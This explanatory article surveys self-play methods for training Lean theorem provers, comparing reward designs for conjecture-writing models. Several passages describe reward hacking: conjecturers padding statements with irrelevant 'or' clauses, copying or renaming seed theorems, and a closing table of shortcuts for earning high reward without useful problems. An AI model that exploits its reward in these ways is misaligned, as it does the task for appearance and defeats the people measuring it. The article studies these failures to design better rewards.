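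The prover, the conjecturer and the judge, which Bailey and colleagues call the guide, all start as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 7B. This model had lost much of its ability to follow instructions while training on Lean, and only 55% of its grades came in a usable format. The team therefore fine-tuned the guide on 2,048 well-formatted examples and then left it unchanged. The other two copies keep training. Each round has four steps:

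1. For every target that the prover has never solved, the conjecturer reads the target and writes one simpler statement that should help to prove it.
2. The prover samples 8 proofs of every target and every conjecture, and Lean checks them.
3. The prover trains on the accepted proofs of statements with a pass rate of at most one half.
4. The conjecturer trains on its conjectures, with more weight on those that earned a higher reward.

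Unlike STP's conjecturer, this one starts from statements that the prover hasn't proved.

### The reward for two conjectures

SGS rewards a conjecture with a difficulty term multiplied by the guide's score. The difficulty term is the usual 1 − p, or 0 if all 8 attempts fail. SGS also sets it to 0 for the easiest 30% of the round's conjectures.

The guide gives three grades. Relevance runs from 0 to 5, with 5 for a lemma that would make the target much easier. Complexity of the conclusion runs from 0, for a single clear claim, to 4, for three or more largely unrelated claims joined by "or". Redundancy is 1 if the statement has unnecessary hypotheses and 0 otherwise. The score is

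relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy),

except that it is 0 if this sum is negative or if complexity is 3 or 4. The highest possible score is 8.

Suppose the target is the earlier inequality a²/b + b²/c + c²/a ≥ a + b + c for positive numbers, and the conjecturer writes one of these:

```lean
theorem useful (a b : ℝ) (hb : b > 0) :
    a ^ 2 / b ≥ 2 * a - b := by sorry

theorem disguised (a b c : ℝ) (hb : b > 0) :
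    a * b * c > 7 ∨ a + b = c ^ 3 ∨ a ^ 2 / b ≥ 2 * a - b := by sorry
```

The target follows from three uses of `useful`. In `disguised`, the same claim comes after two irrelevant ones that are usually false. The table assumes that the prover finds two proofs of `useful` and one of `disguised`, and that neither is among the easiest 30%.

| | `useful` | `disguised` |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted proofs, out of 8 | 2 | 1 |
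| Difficulty term | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| Relevance | 5 | 3 |
| Complexity | 0 | 4 |
| Redundancy | 0 | 0 |
| Guide's score | 8 | 0 |
| Reward | 6 | 0 |

If `useful` also included the unnecessary assumption a > 0, its score would drop to 7 and its reward to 5.25. If rewards depended only on difficulty, `disguised` would get a higher reward than `useful` despite containing no new mathematics. Finally, SGS rescales each round's rewards to run from 0 to 1.

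### Conclusions full of "or"

Bailey and colleagues ran the same system without the guide's score. After about 4 million samples (model outputs), the conjecturer began to write many more statements that the prover could solve. These statements had long conclusions, often with many clauses joined by "or". Fewer than 10% of the targets have such a conclusion, but the share among the conjectures rose to over 80%. The average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the length of a target's. With the guide, both figures stayed close to those of the targets.

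By round 195, the two conjecturers wrote very different statements for the same target, a problem about side lengths. The conjecturer trained with the guide wrote a statement that assumed a particular order of the lengths, which is one of the cases a proof of the target has to consider. The one trained without the guide wrote a convoluted set of alternatives.

Statements with clauses joined by "or" can score well under a reward that favours barely provable statements. Adding a clause with "or" can never make a true statement false, but it can make the statement harder to prove, because the prover has to work out which clause to prove or split the problem into cases.

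Suppose the prover can prove a claim in 60% of its attempts. With 8 attempts, the formula from the previous section, 1 − p − (1 − p)^8, gives an average difficulty reward of 0.40, and the claim may well be among the easiest 30%, which earn nothing. If the conjecturer uses "or" to add two unprovable clauses, and the prover picks one of the three at random to prove, the pass rate drops to 20% and the average reward rises to 0.63. This can work even if the conjecturer can't identify which clause is true. If each of three independent guesses has a 30% chance of being true, at least one is true 66% of the time.

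This also explains why more solvable problems did not lead to more solved targets. Without the guide, the prover had more statements to train on than in the full system, but it had solved fewer targets at every point in training. Those statements gave it practice in finding the provable clause, which is of little use for the targets because most of them have only one clause.

Other kinds of self-play have similar problems. *Anchoring Self-Play for Code Repair*, by Choi, Kaya and colleagues, trains a model to plant bugs in programs and fix them. It notes that unit tests confirm that a fix is correct but not that the bug is realistic. According to *R-Diverse* (2026), an earlier self-play method called R-Zero typically stops improving or gets worse after three rounds. *R-Diverse* attributes this to questions that look varied but keep exercising the same few skills.

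### What each part contributes

The table compares SGS with three versions that each lack part of it. The "fitted ceiling" is the cumulative solve rate that a run would approach if it continued forever, estimated from a curve fitted to its results. Plain reinforcement learning trains the prover the same way but without conjectures.

| Version | Target in the prompt | Guide | Conjecturer trains | Result |
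|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGS | yes | yes | yes | fitted ceiling 67.1% |
| No guide | yes | no | yes | fitted ceiling 65.5% |
| Frozen conjecturer | yes | no | no | between "no guide" and plain reinforcement learning |
| No conditioning | no | no | yes | no better than plain reinforcement learning |

The last two versions also lack the guide, so the run without the guide is the right comparison for both.

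Leaving the target out of the prompt did the most damage. In that version, the prompt asked for a non-trivial theorem from a random area of mathematics, and the reward used only the difficulty term. The conjecturer learned to write many statements of suitable difficulty, as measured by pass rate, but training on them didn't raise the solve rate on the targets.

Freezing the conjecturer prevents it from learning to exploit the reward, but the supply of useful problems shrinks. When SGS was run with a frozen conjecturer, the prover soon mastered the kinds of statement that the untrained conjecturer writes, so fewer were usable in each round, and the method gradually turned into plain reinforcement learning. This experiment may exaggerate the drawbacks of a fixed generator, because SGS gets only one conjecture per unsolved target in each round, while AlphaProof's fixed generator supplies millions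 of variants of a single problem.

The conjecturer trained without the guide collapsed but still beat the frozen one, presumably because it had supplied many useful problems before collapsing. Training the conjecturer on the right targets seems to matter more than judging its output, at least in runs of this length.

### Reading the fitted ceilings

To estimate the ceilings, Bailey and colleagues fitted each run's cumulative solve rate R to the curve

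R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B),

where C is the number of samples so far, R₀ the solve rate at the start, and A the ceiling. M is the number of samples at which the run is halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B = 1, a run has covered 90% of the distance after 9M samples and 99% after 99M. The last stretch is therefore slow, and A is always an extrapolation. The fits leave out the first 100,000 samples, when the solve rate rises unusually fast.

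Removing the guide from SGS lowered the fitted ceiling by 1.6 points. When Bailey and colleagues refitted the SGS curve to 100 random halves of the data, the ceiling had a standard deviation of 1.1%. If the ceiling without the guide is about as uncertain and the errors are independent, the difference between the two has a standard deviation of 1.1 × √2, or about 1.6, which is as large as the difference itself. Dropping the last 30% of the SGS data also lowered the ceiling by 1.6%.

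The refits show how uncertain the curve is for one run, but not how much a second run would differ from the first. Bailey and colleagues appear to report one run per version. There is therefore much stronger evidence that the conjecturer collapses without the guide than that the collapse leaves many more targets unsolved.

The ceiling for SGS is 7% higher than for plain reinforcement learning. This apparently means percentage points, which would put the reinforcement learning ceiling at about 60%. The difference is well beyond the uncertainty of the fits, and SGS passed the reinforcement learning ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds, so its advantage doesn't depend on extrapolating its curve.

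SGS's lead in actual solutions is smaller. Reinforcement learning solved 1,977 targets (59.5%) in 4 million samples and never solved the other 1,346. SGS solved close to 10% of those 1,346 (roughly 130) in 8 million samples. Even if SGS also solved every target that reinforcement learning did, its solve rate would be about 63.5%, a lead of 4 points with twice as many samples. Reinforcement learning may have missed some of the 1,346 through bad luck, and a second run would probably solve a few of them.

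Another result suggests that the conjectures helped with their own targets. For the last 300 targets that SGS solved, a target's conjecture was suitable for training increasingly often as the solution approached. However, this could also happen simply because the prover and the conjecturer both improve over time.

SGS also overtook STP after about a million samples. After 6.3 million, it had solved more targets than the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did with four attempts at each. The large model made about 13,000 attempts in all, while SGS used nearly 500 times as many samples and trained on the targets as it went. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the small model had become the better prover.

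### When the prover's proofs lose variety

A second failure starts with the prover. Suppose it tries induction in half of its attempts at a conjecture and direct calculation in the other half, and only induction works, so the pass rate is 50%. If training makes the prover choose the same method every time, the pass rate becomes either 0% or 100%. The difficulty term is 0 in both cases, so the conjecturer gets no reward and can't learn what to write.

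Bailey and colleagues trained the prover with CISPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each attempt with the average for the same statement. The prover's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability over possible next words, fell rapidly, and pass rates clustered at 0 and 1. The conjecturer stopped learning, and the fitted ceiling was essentially the same as for CISPO without a conjecturer.

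*Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) studied a similar method, GRPO, on about 9,600 LeanWorkbook and miniF2F problems. Training improved the prover's results with up to 16 attempts per problem, but with several hundred attempts the trained prover solved fewer problems than the original model. To solve more problems within 512 attempts, a prover has to get better at problems it solves about once in 512 tries. But GRPO mostly reinforced proofs that were already likely, and almost never raised the probability of the rarest correct ones.

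One remedy is to give unusual correct proofs a higher reward. Among 32 sampled proofs, a correct one gets a reward of 0.75 if it is the one the model was most likely to write, and almost 1 if it is the least likely. The table shows how many problems each version solved in one pass through the data.

| Training | Solved, out of 9,600 |
|---|---|
| None | 7,707 |
| GRPO | 7,860 |
| GRPO with higher rewards for unlikely proofs | 8,023 |
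| The same, with two updates per batch | 8,065 |

The improved versions also used a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model, so the new reward may not account for the whole gain.

*Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers* (Burton, 2026) reports a more extreme case. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL solved 42 of 244 miniF2F problems with 32 attempts each, and still 42 with 64. When Burton made the attempts start with different tactics or hints, the model solved 58 with 32 attempts and 60 with 64. However, 42 problems is only 17%, and Dong and Ma's comparison gives about 52% for the same model with 128 attempts. Something in Burton's setup probably lowered the model's score, which could have exaggerated the plateau.

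SGS avoids the problem by excluding statements with a pass rate above one half from the prover's training, so the prover doesn't keep practising proofs it already writes reliably. This rule alone slowed the loss of entropy, and entropy stayed stable when the conjecturer was also running. Bailey and colleagues suspect that new conjectures keep the prover's proofs varied, and that varied proofs in turn produce the intermediate pass rates from which the conjecturer learns. They suggest that methods like CISPO could also work with an added reward for entropy or a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

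Rewarding the conjecturer for easier problems may not be enough. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested this in Absolute Zero, a system in which one model both poses and solves programming tasks. A reward that peaked at a pass rate of one half had little effect on entropy and lowered final accuracy by 2%.

### A judge that doesn't learn

The guide works partly because its designers had already seen what could go wrong. Bailey and colleagues did a long test run, read the generated problems, and wrote a rubric for the guide that penalizes the flaws they found, explicitly including "or" clauses. So it is unsurprising that SGS produces few of them, and this doesn't show that the guide would catch a new way of exploiting the reward. One might well appear in a longer run or with a stronger conjecturer.

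The scoring formula has gaps too. A clear statement unrelated to the target gets a relevance of 1 and a score of 4, half the maximum. An exact copy of the target gets a relevance of 0, but can still score 3 if it is clearly written. In practice the copy would rarely earn a reward, because the prover has never solved the target. The rubric also has no item for contradictory hypotheses, so a conjecture with a well-hidden contradiction could be difficult, relevant and simple, and earn a high reward.

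During the SGS run, the guide's average score started high and stayed there, while most of the rise in the reward came from the difficulty term. So the guide mainly kept the conjecturer from getting worse. Bailey and colleagues think a fixed guide probably isn't enough for the hardest problems, because what counts as a useful stepping stone changes as the prover improves. They suggest training the guide on the run itself, for example by giving high scores to conjectures that were soon followed by a solution of their target. Another option, which *CompassPlay* (2026) tests on the same 3,323 targets, is to replace the guide's score with a reward computed from the prover's gradients.

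### Filtering tasks or changing the reward

The guide changes only the conjecturer's reward. If the conjecturer writes a convoluted statement and the prover solves it in one of 8 attempts, the guide's score is 0, but the prover still trains on the proof. One could instead filter bad conjectures out of the prover's training data.

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue that such a filter matters more than the reward. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write short Python programs and predict their output. Their filter, which they call a gate, accepts a program only if it runs without errors and gives the same output twice. They repeated the experiment in a small artificial language in which every program that runs has exactly one output, a whole number.

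The model earned its reward as a solver either for producing the correct output or for agreeing with its own other answers. The second reward doesn't require a correct answer, so the model can maximize it by giving the same wrong answer every time. The table shows accuracy after training, with ranges covering different ways of calculating the reward for writing programs.

| Solver's reward | Gate | Python | Artificial language |
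|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 14% | 53% |
| Correct output | on | 71% | 61% |
| Agreement | on | 67% | 60–63% |
| Correct output | off | below 1% | 50–58% |
| Agreement | off | below 1% | 18–38% |

Every reward, even agreement, worked with the gate, but in Python none worked without it. Rewarding the correct output didn't help there because the model filled the training data with programs whose output changes from run to run, for example because Python can print the same set in a different order each time.

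Self-play in Lean most resembles the "correct output, gate off" row for the artificial language, since the checker gives the same verdict on a proof each time, apart from occasional timeouts. In that row, the model neither collapsed nor clearly improved. Pu and colleagues explain that such an environment already does the gate's job. Their result is therefore a good reason to keep the checker strict, but it has little bearing on "or" statements. `disguised` would pass any test for faulty tasks, such as programs that print different things on different runs, because it is a valid theorem with a valid proof.

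A filter against contrived statements would need to test something else, such as the number of clauses or the guide's own grade. *SCOPE* (2026), which writes tasks about documents, includes quality gates of this sort. Without them, its task-writing model drifted to generic tasks unrelated to the document. Pu and colleagues point out that one could combine the guide's score with a hard filter, but Bailey and colleagues' ablations don't include one.

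Pu and colleagues also measured how much a filter can miss. They let a fixed share of the faulty programs through and rewarded the model for agreeing with itself. Accuracy was 67.4% with a perfect filter, 66.8% when 5% of faulty programs got through and 65.1% at 20%, but it dropped to 0.4% at 40%. Even at 5%, the model's agreement with itself rose far above its real accuracy on the training tasks. In another run, they began letting 5% through only after 150 steps, and accuracy at step 500 was 48%, compared with 69% for a perfect filter. This is much worse than the 66.8% reached when 5% got through from the start, which suggests that single runs vary a lot.

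The supply of useful tasks can run out even with strict filtering. Late in the run with the perfect gate, fewer than 1% of the proposed programs entered the training data, mainly because few were at the right difficulty for the solver. Once the model had to reuse old tasks, progress slowed and then stopped. Letting in more faulty programs didn't help, so Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding tasks from outside. In SGS, the unsolved targets in the conjecturer's prompt partly serve this purpose.

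## Rewarding problems for what they teach the prover

Suppose a prover succeeds in a quarter of its attempts at each of two statements: that a²/b ≥ 2a − b for positive a and b, and that 30 divides n⁵ − n for every natural number n. A reward based on the pass rate would be the same for both. But if the target problem is the earlier inequality a²/b + b²/c + c²/a ≥ a + b + c, the first statement is most of the proof and the second is irrelevant.

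The guide in SGS uses a language model's judgment to tell such statements apart. Researchers have also tried to measure the difference, either by estimating how much a problem improves the prover or by examining how a new theorem relates to other theorems.

### Training a copy and testing it

The most direct method is to train on the new problems and see whether the prover gets better at something else. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, do this in a system called SOAR. It uses questions in ordinary language with short final answers, so no proof checker is involved. Two copies of Llama 3.2 3B play the parts of conjecturer and prover. The first, the teacher, writes questions along with their answers, and the second, the student, learns to give those answers. Each round has four steps:

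1. The teacher writes 256 questions, in four groups of 64.
2. For each group, four copies of the student train on its questions for at least ten short steps. There are four because such short training runs give noisy results.
3. Each copy answers 64 reference questions. The group's reward is the average gain in accuracy over the student before this training, and all 64 questions in the group get the same reward.
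4. The teacher trains on these rewards, and the student returns to its earlier state.

If the average gain over three rounds exceeds one percentage point, a copy trained on the best group becomes the new student. The teacher then has to find questions that help this better student. A one-point gain amounts to solving about two thirds of one more reference question, so the method relies on averaging very small differences.

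The reference questions come from competition problems that the model had failed to solve in 128 attempts. Half were for training and half for testing, and the teacher saw none of them. The table gives the share of test problems that a fresh student solved within 32 attempts after training on the hard problems and some extra questions.

| Extra questions | MATH | HARP | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
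| None | 9.6% | 8.2% | 6.9% |
| From a teacher rewarded for difficulty | 14.1% | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| From SOAR | 18.9% | 12.3% | 10.6–12.0% |
| 128 human-written questions from MATH | 21.8% | 11.9% | 14.6% |
| 6,750 human-written questions from MATH | 22.0% | 16.2% | 13.1% |

SOAR beat the difficulty reward on all three sets, although the results varied a lot between runs. On MATH, the standard deviations were 5.3 points for SOAR and 7.5 for the difficulty reward, both larger than the difference of 4.8 points. One of the three teachers trained for difficulty produced questions that hardly helped, which pulled down that reward's average.

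The difficulty reward also narrowed the range of questions. Teachers trained for difficulty scored 11 on a measure of how many distinct ideas a set of 128 questions contains, compared with 35 for the untrained model and 32 and 35 for the teachers trained by SOAR.

Only about a third of the questions SOAR collected had correct answers, according to Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 55% for the difficulty reward. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that a clear and varied set of questions matters more than correct answers. This probably doesn't apply in Lean, where a false statement never earns the prover a reward.

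The method takes a lot of compute. One run used 32 GPUs for 48 to 60 hours, or about 1,500 to 1,900 GPU-hours, and yielded between 128 and 256 questions. On MATH, 128 existing questions worked slightly better than the generated ones. Using this much compute therefore makes sense only where nobody has written suitable practice problems, which is often true of research mathematics.

Sparse rewards would also be an obstacle in theorem proving. In Dong and Ma's stalled Isabelle run, the unproved statements had an average pass rate of 0.0052%. If the reference set contained 64 such statements and the prover attempted each once, the chance of even one success would be about 0.3%. A group of problems that doubled the prover's pass rate would raise this chance to about 0.7%, so almost every group would get a reward of 0. The reference set would need easier statements or far more attempts.

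### Predicting the effect from gradients

*CompassPlay* estimates the effect of a training step on a new problem without taking the step. Let θ stand for the prover's weights and L(θ) for its loss on some reference proofs, which is low when the prover gives those proofs a high probability. The gradient of the loss contains one number per weight, showing how the loss changes as that weight changes. Training lowers the loss by moving the weights a small distance against the gradient.

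Let g be the gradient of the loss on an accepted proof of a new conjecture, and r the gradient of L. A training step on the conjecture changes the weights from θ to θ − ηg, where η is a small number. The benefit for the reference proofs is

U = L(θ) − L(θ − ηg).

For a small step, the change in L is roughly its gradient multiplied by the change in the weights:

L(θ − ηg) = L(θ) − η⟨g, r⟩ + terms of order η².

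Here ⟨g, r⟩ is the inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Substituting this into the first formula gives U ≈ η⟨g, r⟩. A conjecture is therefore useful if its gradient points in a similar direction to the reference gradient.

The inner product also grows with the length of g, so a conjecture can score highly just because its gradient is large. The reward in *CompassPlay* therefore divides by both lengths, which gives the cosine of the angle between the gradients:

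cos(g, r) = ⟨g, r⟩ / (‖g‖ ‖r‖).

The table shows the difference for a model with only two weights and r = (3, 4).

| Conjecture's gradient g | Inner product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 24 | 0.96 |
| (10, 0) | 30 | 0.60 |
| (−4, 3) | 0 | 0 |
| (−3, −4) | −25 | −1 |

Under the approximation, a training step on the second conjecture helps more than a step on the first, but the cosine ranks the first higher. The case for the cosine is therefore empirical. In self-play on programming tasks, with one run of each, the cosine gave 58.3% accuracy on coding and 48.1% on mathematics late in training, compared with 56.0% and 45.2% for the inner product. The inner product was ahead on mathematics until about step 160 of 200.

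The main coding experiment started from Absolute Zero and changed only the reward for posing tasks. The reference was solutions to 32 mathematics problems, which the task-writing model never saw. Over three runs, the cosine reward averaged 58.4% on coding and 50.4% on mathematics, compared with 56.9% and 47.7% for Absolute Zero's difficulty reward. Computing gradients increased the compute for a run from 71 to 95 GPU-hours. After 60 GPU-hours, the two methods were within a quarter of a point on both subjects, so the advantage appeared only late in training.

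The same experiments included a version of SOAR. After 20 rounds and 109 GPU-hours, the model trained with it was less accurate than the untrained model. This isn't a fair test of SOAR, because the original runs had up to 200 rounds and the new version changed several details. But it illustrates how little information SOAR's rewards contain, since each round produced only two to four different rewards for 256 problems, whereas the gradient method scores every problem separately.

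### When the reward favours copies

For theorem proving, *CompassPlay* used the same 3,323 targets and starting model as SGS. Here the conjecturer's prompt contains a seed statement that the prover has already proved, and the accepted proof is the reference.

This rewards copying. The earlier theorem `renamed` is `two_mul_le` with different variable names, so the two have nearly identical proofs and gradients, and the cosine is close to 1. The conjecturer soon learned to write such statements, and by round 75, 96% of the conjectures eligible for a reward were near-copies of their seeds. With a difficulty reward, the share was below 1% by round 40. In an audit of round 39, 77.5% of the conjectures rewarded by cosine matched their seeds exactly apart from names and spacing.

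The remedy was to multiply the cosine by a novelty factor, 1 − J, where

J = (number of tokens in both statements) / (number of tokens in either statement).

Near-copies then stayed below 0.5% from round 60 to the end of the run at round 150.

J is a crude measure, though. The next table compares `two_mul_le` with two other statements. It counts each distinct name or symbol in the Lean code as one token and leaves out the theorems' names.

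| Statement | Tokens in both | Tokens in either | J | Novelty factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2uv ≤ u² + v² | 9 | 13 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| ab + bc + ca ≤ a² + b² + c² | 11 | 12 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The renamed copy scores almost four times as high on novelty as a new theorem. In longer statements, variable names are a smaller share of the tokens, so renaming them raises the score less. In round 40, only 1% of the conjecturer's statements were pure renamings, so it had apparently not learned to exploit this by then, but there was no later audit. A duplicate test that ignores variable names would catch these copies.

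The table below shows what each factor contributed. The last column gives each version's average lead over the difficulty reward, in number of targets, between rounds 15 and 115.

| Reward | Near-copies at round 115 | Average lead |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 71.2% | +3.1 |
| Novelty factor | 0% | −7.9 |
| Cosine times novelty factor | 0% | +13.6 |

By round 150, the prover had solved 2,031 targets with the combined reward and 2,010 with the difficulty reward, in one run each. With the combined reward, it reached 2,010 after 93 rounds and 2,787 GPU-hours, 40% fewer GPU-hours than the 4,652 needed with the difficulty reward.

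The saving and the lead of 21 targets describe the same gap. The saving looks much larger because progress was very slow by then, and the run with the combined reward gained only about 21 targets in its last 57 rounds. A second run of either method might well change the result by 21 targets. Computing the gradients added little computation in Lean, since a round took about 30 GPU-hours with either reward.

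The most puzzling result is in the first row of the table, where a conjecturer that wrote mostly copies did slightly better than one rewarded for difficulty. Perhaps the conjectures had little effect on the solve rate in this setup, or perhaps differences of a few targets are just noise. Either explanation makes the lead of 13.6 less convincing.

A more basic limitation is that the reference gradient requires a proof, which an unsolved target doesn't have. In the Lean experiment, the reward favoured practice for theorems the prover could already prove. Human-written proofs of harder theorems could serve as the reference instead, much as solutions to mathematics problems did in the coding experiment.

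### Rewarding theorems that later proofs use

Mathematicians value a lemma partly for the proofs that use it, and one can judge generated theorems the same way. Kaliszyk and Urban (2014), in *Learning-assisted Theorem Proving with Millions of Lemmas*, did this with the library of the proof assistant HOL Light and with Flyspeck, a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres. Every inference step in these libraries proves a statement, but people name and reuse only a tiny fraction of these statements. Kaliszyk and Urban estimated how useful each of the others would be and gave automated provers access to the best ones, up to millions of them. These added lemmas, combined with a learned method for choosing relevant facts, significantly improved the provers' results on new conjectures.

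Minimo has no such mechanism, because it never adds the theorems it proves to its library. Poesia and colleagues suggested notions of usefulness for future work, and *Usefulness-Driven Learning of Formal Mathematics* develops this idea in a system called UseFor. UseFor keeps Minimo's loop of posing and proving but tests each theorem for usefulness. A theorem counts as useful if later proofs use it or if having it makes other proofs more likely.

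A lemma can make a prover much more likely to find a proof. Suppose a proof takes nine steps and the prover chooses each step correctly half the time. Its chance of finding the proof in one attempt is 0.5⁹, or about 0.2%. If a lemma replaces six of the steps with one, four steps remain and the chance rises to 0.5⁴, or about 6%.

UseFor learned from scratch in arithmetic, propositional logic and group theory. The evaluation counted how often proofs used the generated lemmas and had a language model judge their usefulness. The system produced many useful theorems by both measures. The first measure is very close to the system's training objective, so good results on it are unsurprising. Neither measure shows whether the prover can now prove more theorems that people care about.

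A conjecturer can also exploit a reward for reuse by generating many theorems that use the same lemma but aren't worth proving. For example, Minimo's nine-step conjecture about repeated multiplication by the identity element e is easier to prove with the lemma that e · e = e. If the conjecturer generates a hundred theorems of this kind, that lemma gets credit for a hundred uses. To prevent this, the system would have to give more credit for uses in theorems that are themselves worth proving, such as target problems.

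### Do provers reuse lemmas at all?

A larger library helps only if the prover uses it. *Is This LLM Library Learning?* (Berlot-Attwell, Sesterhenn and colleagues, 2026) tested this with LEGO-Prover, an earlier system that prompts a language model, without training it, to build a library of lemmas in Isabelle. One part of the system turns informal proofs into formal ones, with lemmas from the library in its prompt. Another part proves and revises lemmas for the library.

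The researchers counted how many lemmas appeared by name in an accepted proof of a miniF2F problem, and how many appeared in more than one. With GPT-4o mini, the prompts for successful attempts contained 583 different lemmas. Of these, 47 appeared in a proof, but only one appeared in more than one. Even that one doesn't really count because, according to *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025), an earlier version of the study, it was part of a faulty step that an automatic repair replaced. With Llama 3.1 8B, 231 of 721 lemmas appeared in a proof, and three appeared in more than one. Three other models, tested on fewer problems, reused no lemmas across proofs.

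The lemmas were often too specialized. One of them says that

(2 + 3)(2² + 3²)(2⁴ + 3⁴)… = 3^(2ⁿ) − 2^(2ⁿ),

where the product has n factors. It is a neat result, and the system's proof of one problem follows it almost word for word, but it is hard to imagine a second problem that needs it.

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also found that the prover very rarely closely adapted the same lemma in two different problems. They checked this by measuring how much of each lemma's text reappeared in the proofs.

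LEGO-Prover had nevertheless reported a gain of 10.7 percentage points on miniF2F. Most of this kind of gain seems to come from extra compute. LEGO-Prover uses 6 to 14 times as much per attempt as Draft, Sketch, and Prove, the simpler system used for comparison. The table shows miniF2F solve rates under the usual comparison and with LEGO-Prover limited to about the same compute as the simpler system. The first three rows cover only 10 to 20% of the test problems.

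| Language model | LEGO-Prover, usual compute | LEGO-Prover, equal compute | Draft, Sketch, and Prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.3% | 23.8% | 23.1% |
| o3-mini | 27.8% | 15.3% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 30.6% | 15.3% | 20.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 25.8% | 17.5% | 35.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.0% | 15.7% | 8.2% |

LEGO-Prover keeps a clear lead only with Llama. To find out why, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues reran the Llama version without letting problems share lemmas. It solved 30.9%, slightly more than before, so lemma reuse can't explain the lead. They suspect that Llama is better at improving existing proofs than at writing new ones.

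These results count only partly against UseFor. Competition problems have little in common, whereas theorems within one theory build on each other. In Kasaura and colleagues' loop, for example, o3 could prove the theorem about intersections of alpha-open sets only when its prompt included earlier results. The results also don't cover models trained with a reward for reuse, which Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suggest trying. Evaluating any such system still requires a comparison at equal compute and a run with sharing turned off.

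### Rewarding coverage

The last approach values a theorem for how much new territory it opens up. It comes from Chen and Li, whose network of theorems, or theorem graph, appeared earlier in connection with self-play. Let s(x, f) be the pass rate of prover f on theorem x, and let a theorem count as known if its pass rate is at least p. Two theorems x and y may be connected only if

|s(x, f) − s(y, f)| ≤ p/2 for every prover f under consideration.

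Therefore, if a prover knows x, its pass rate on every neighbour of x is at least p/2, which is high enough for the prover to find a proof by sampling. Chen and Li assume that after training on such neighbours, the prover knows all but a fraction ε of the theorems in its training distribution.

If the earlier connectivity condition holds, so that at least a share 1/κ of the connections of any finite set lead out of it, then with high probability the number of known theorems after t rounds is at least

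C · ((1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²)))^(2t),

where C depends on the starting theorems. The number of known theorems thus grows exponentially if ε is below 1/(2κ²). In the branching tree where every point has three neighbours, κ = 3 works, so ε has to be below 1/18, or 5.6%. With ε = 1%, the guaranteed growth is about 10% per round. Over 48 rounds, the length of the STP run in Lean, that would be a factor of about 90.

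The assumptions are hard to satisfy, first because the theory covers "every prover". A language model could memorize the proof of x and still be unable to prove y, and a theory that allows for such a model can't connect x and y. The graph would have few connections except between near-copies. The theory needs a narrower class of provers, such as those that a particular training method produces, but nobody knows what the graph would look like for them.

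The theory also assumes a neighbour oracle, a procedure that lists all the neighbours of any theorem. Chen and Li give an example with discrete logarithms. In a group where every element is a power of g, each theorem states that some whole number z satisfies gᶻ = h for a given h. Multiplying h by g or g⁻¹ gives two neighbouring theorems, whose solutions are z + 1 and z − 1. The oracle is easy to compute here, but the graph is a single ring. Only two connections lead out of a stretch of the ring, however long it is, so the known set can't grow exponentially.

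In practice, a trained conjecturer has to replace the oracle, and nothing guarantees that its variants are about as hard as the seeds. Chen and Li also point out that their conjecturer doesn't adapt to the current prover and can't combine two theorems. For example, it can't propose "X implies Z" from "X implies Y" and "Y implies Z".

### Two provers that know equally many theorems

The second part of the theory is about which theorems a prover knows. For example, a set of ten theorems might have five about inequalities (P1 to P5) and five about divisibility (Q1 to Q5). Within each topic, each theorem is connected to every other, and the only connection between the topics joins P5 to Q1.

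One prover knows the theorems P1 and P2, and another knows P1 and Q2. Only the five inequalities are within one step of what the first prover knows, but all ten theorems are within one step of what the second knows. Chen and Li interpret a step as a piece of reasoning that reduces a new theorem to a known one, so the second prover should be able to work out more.

They measure this with a formula for the diversity of a set of training theorems. Start from a random theorem in the set and take τ random steps through the graph. Let D(x) be the chance of ending at x, and let π(x) be the number of connections x has, divided by the sum of these numbers over all theorems. The diversity is

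1 / Σ D(x)² / π(x),

where the sum runs over all theorems x and is worked out before dividing 1 by it. The highest possible value is 1. With τ = 1, the diversity is 0.46 for P1 and P2 and 0.80 for P1 and Q2.

Dividing these values by the largest π(x), which is 5/42, gives a lower bound on the number of theorems within one step. The bounds are 3.9 and 6.7, and the true numbers are 5 and 10. The formula underestimates both counts but ranks the two sets correctly.

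The improved conjecturer mentioned earlier chooses its steps to maximize this diversity. For example, P5 has five neighbours, so an ordinary random step from it leads to Q1 one time in five, while the improved conjecturer goes there about half the time. This helps most when topics are large and have few links between them, since an ordinary random walk can then spend many steps inside one topic.

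Computing the diversity requires searching through neighbours of neighbours, which is impractical if each theorem has thousands of neighbours. Chen and Li therefore propose training a model to represent theorems as vectors, so that theorems leading to the same places have similar vectors. STP's reweighting also compares vectors, but it favours conjectures similar to the unproved targets, whereas the diversity measure favours conjectures that differ from each other. Because it ignores the targets, a hundred theorems about pointlessly long sums count as much as a hundred in number theory. And if the vectors mostly reflect wording, a conjecturer could increase its score by using unusual notation.

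### Cost, evidence and shortcuts

The next table compares the four approaches. Its last column gives the easiest way for a conjecturer to earn a high reward without writing useful problems.

| Approach | Extra computation | Evidence | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train and test (Sundaram and colleagues) | 16 short training runs per 256 problems | Repeated runs on informal mathematics with a small model | Copy reference problems, if it can see them |
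| Gradient alignment (*CompassPlay*) | Gradients for accepted proofs and reference proofs | Three runs in coding, one in Lean | Rename the seed |
| Reuse (*Usefulness-Driven Learning of Formal Mathematics*) | Testing theorems in other proofs | Three small domains, starting from axioms | Write a trivial lemma and many theorems that need it |
| Coverage (Chen and Li) | Searching the graph or training a model of it | A mathematical proof, without experiments | Write varied but pointless theorems |

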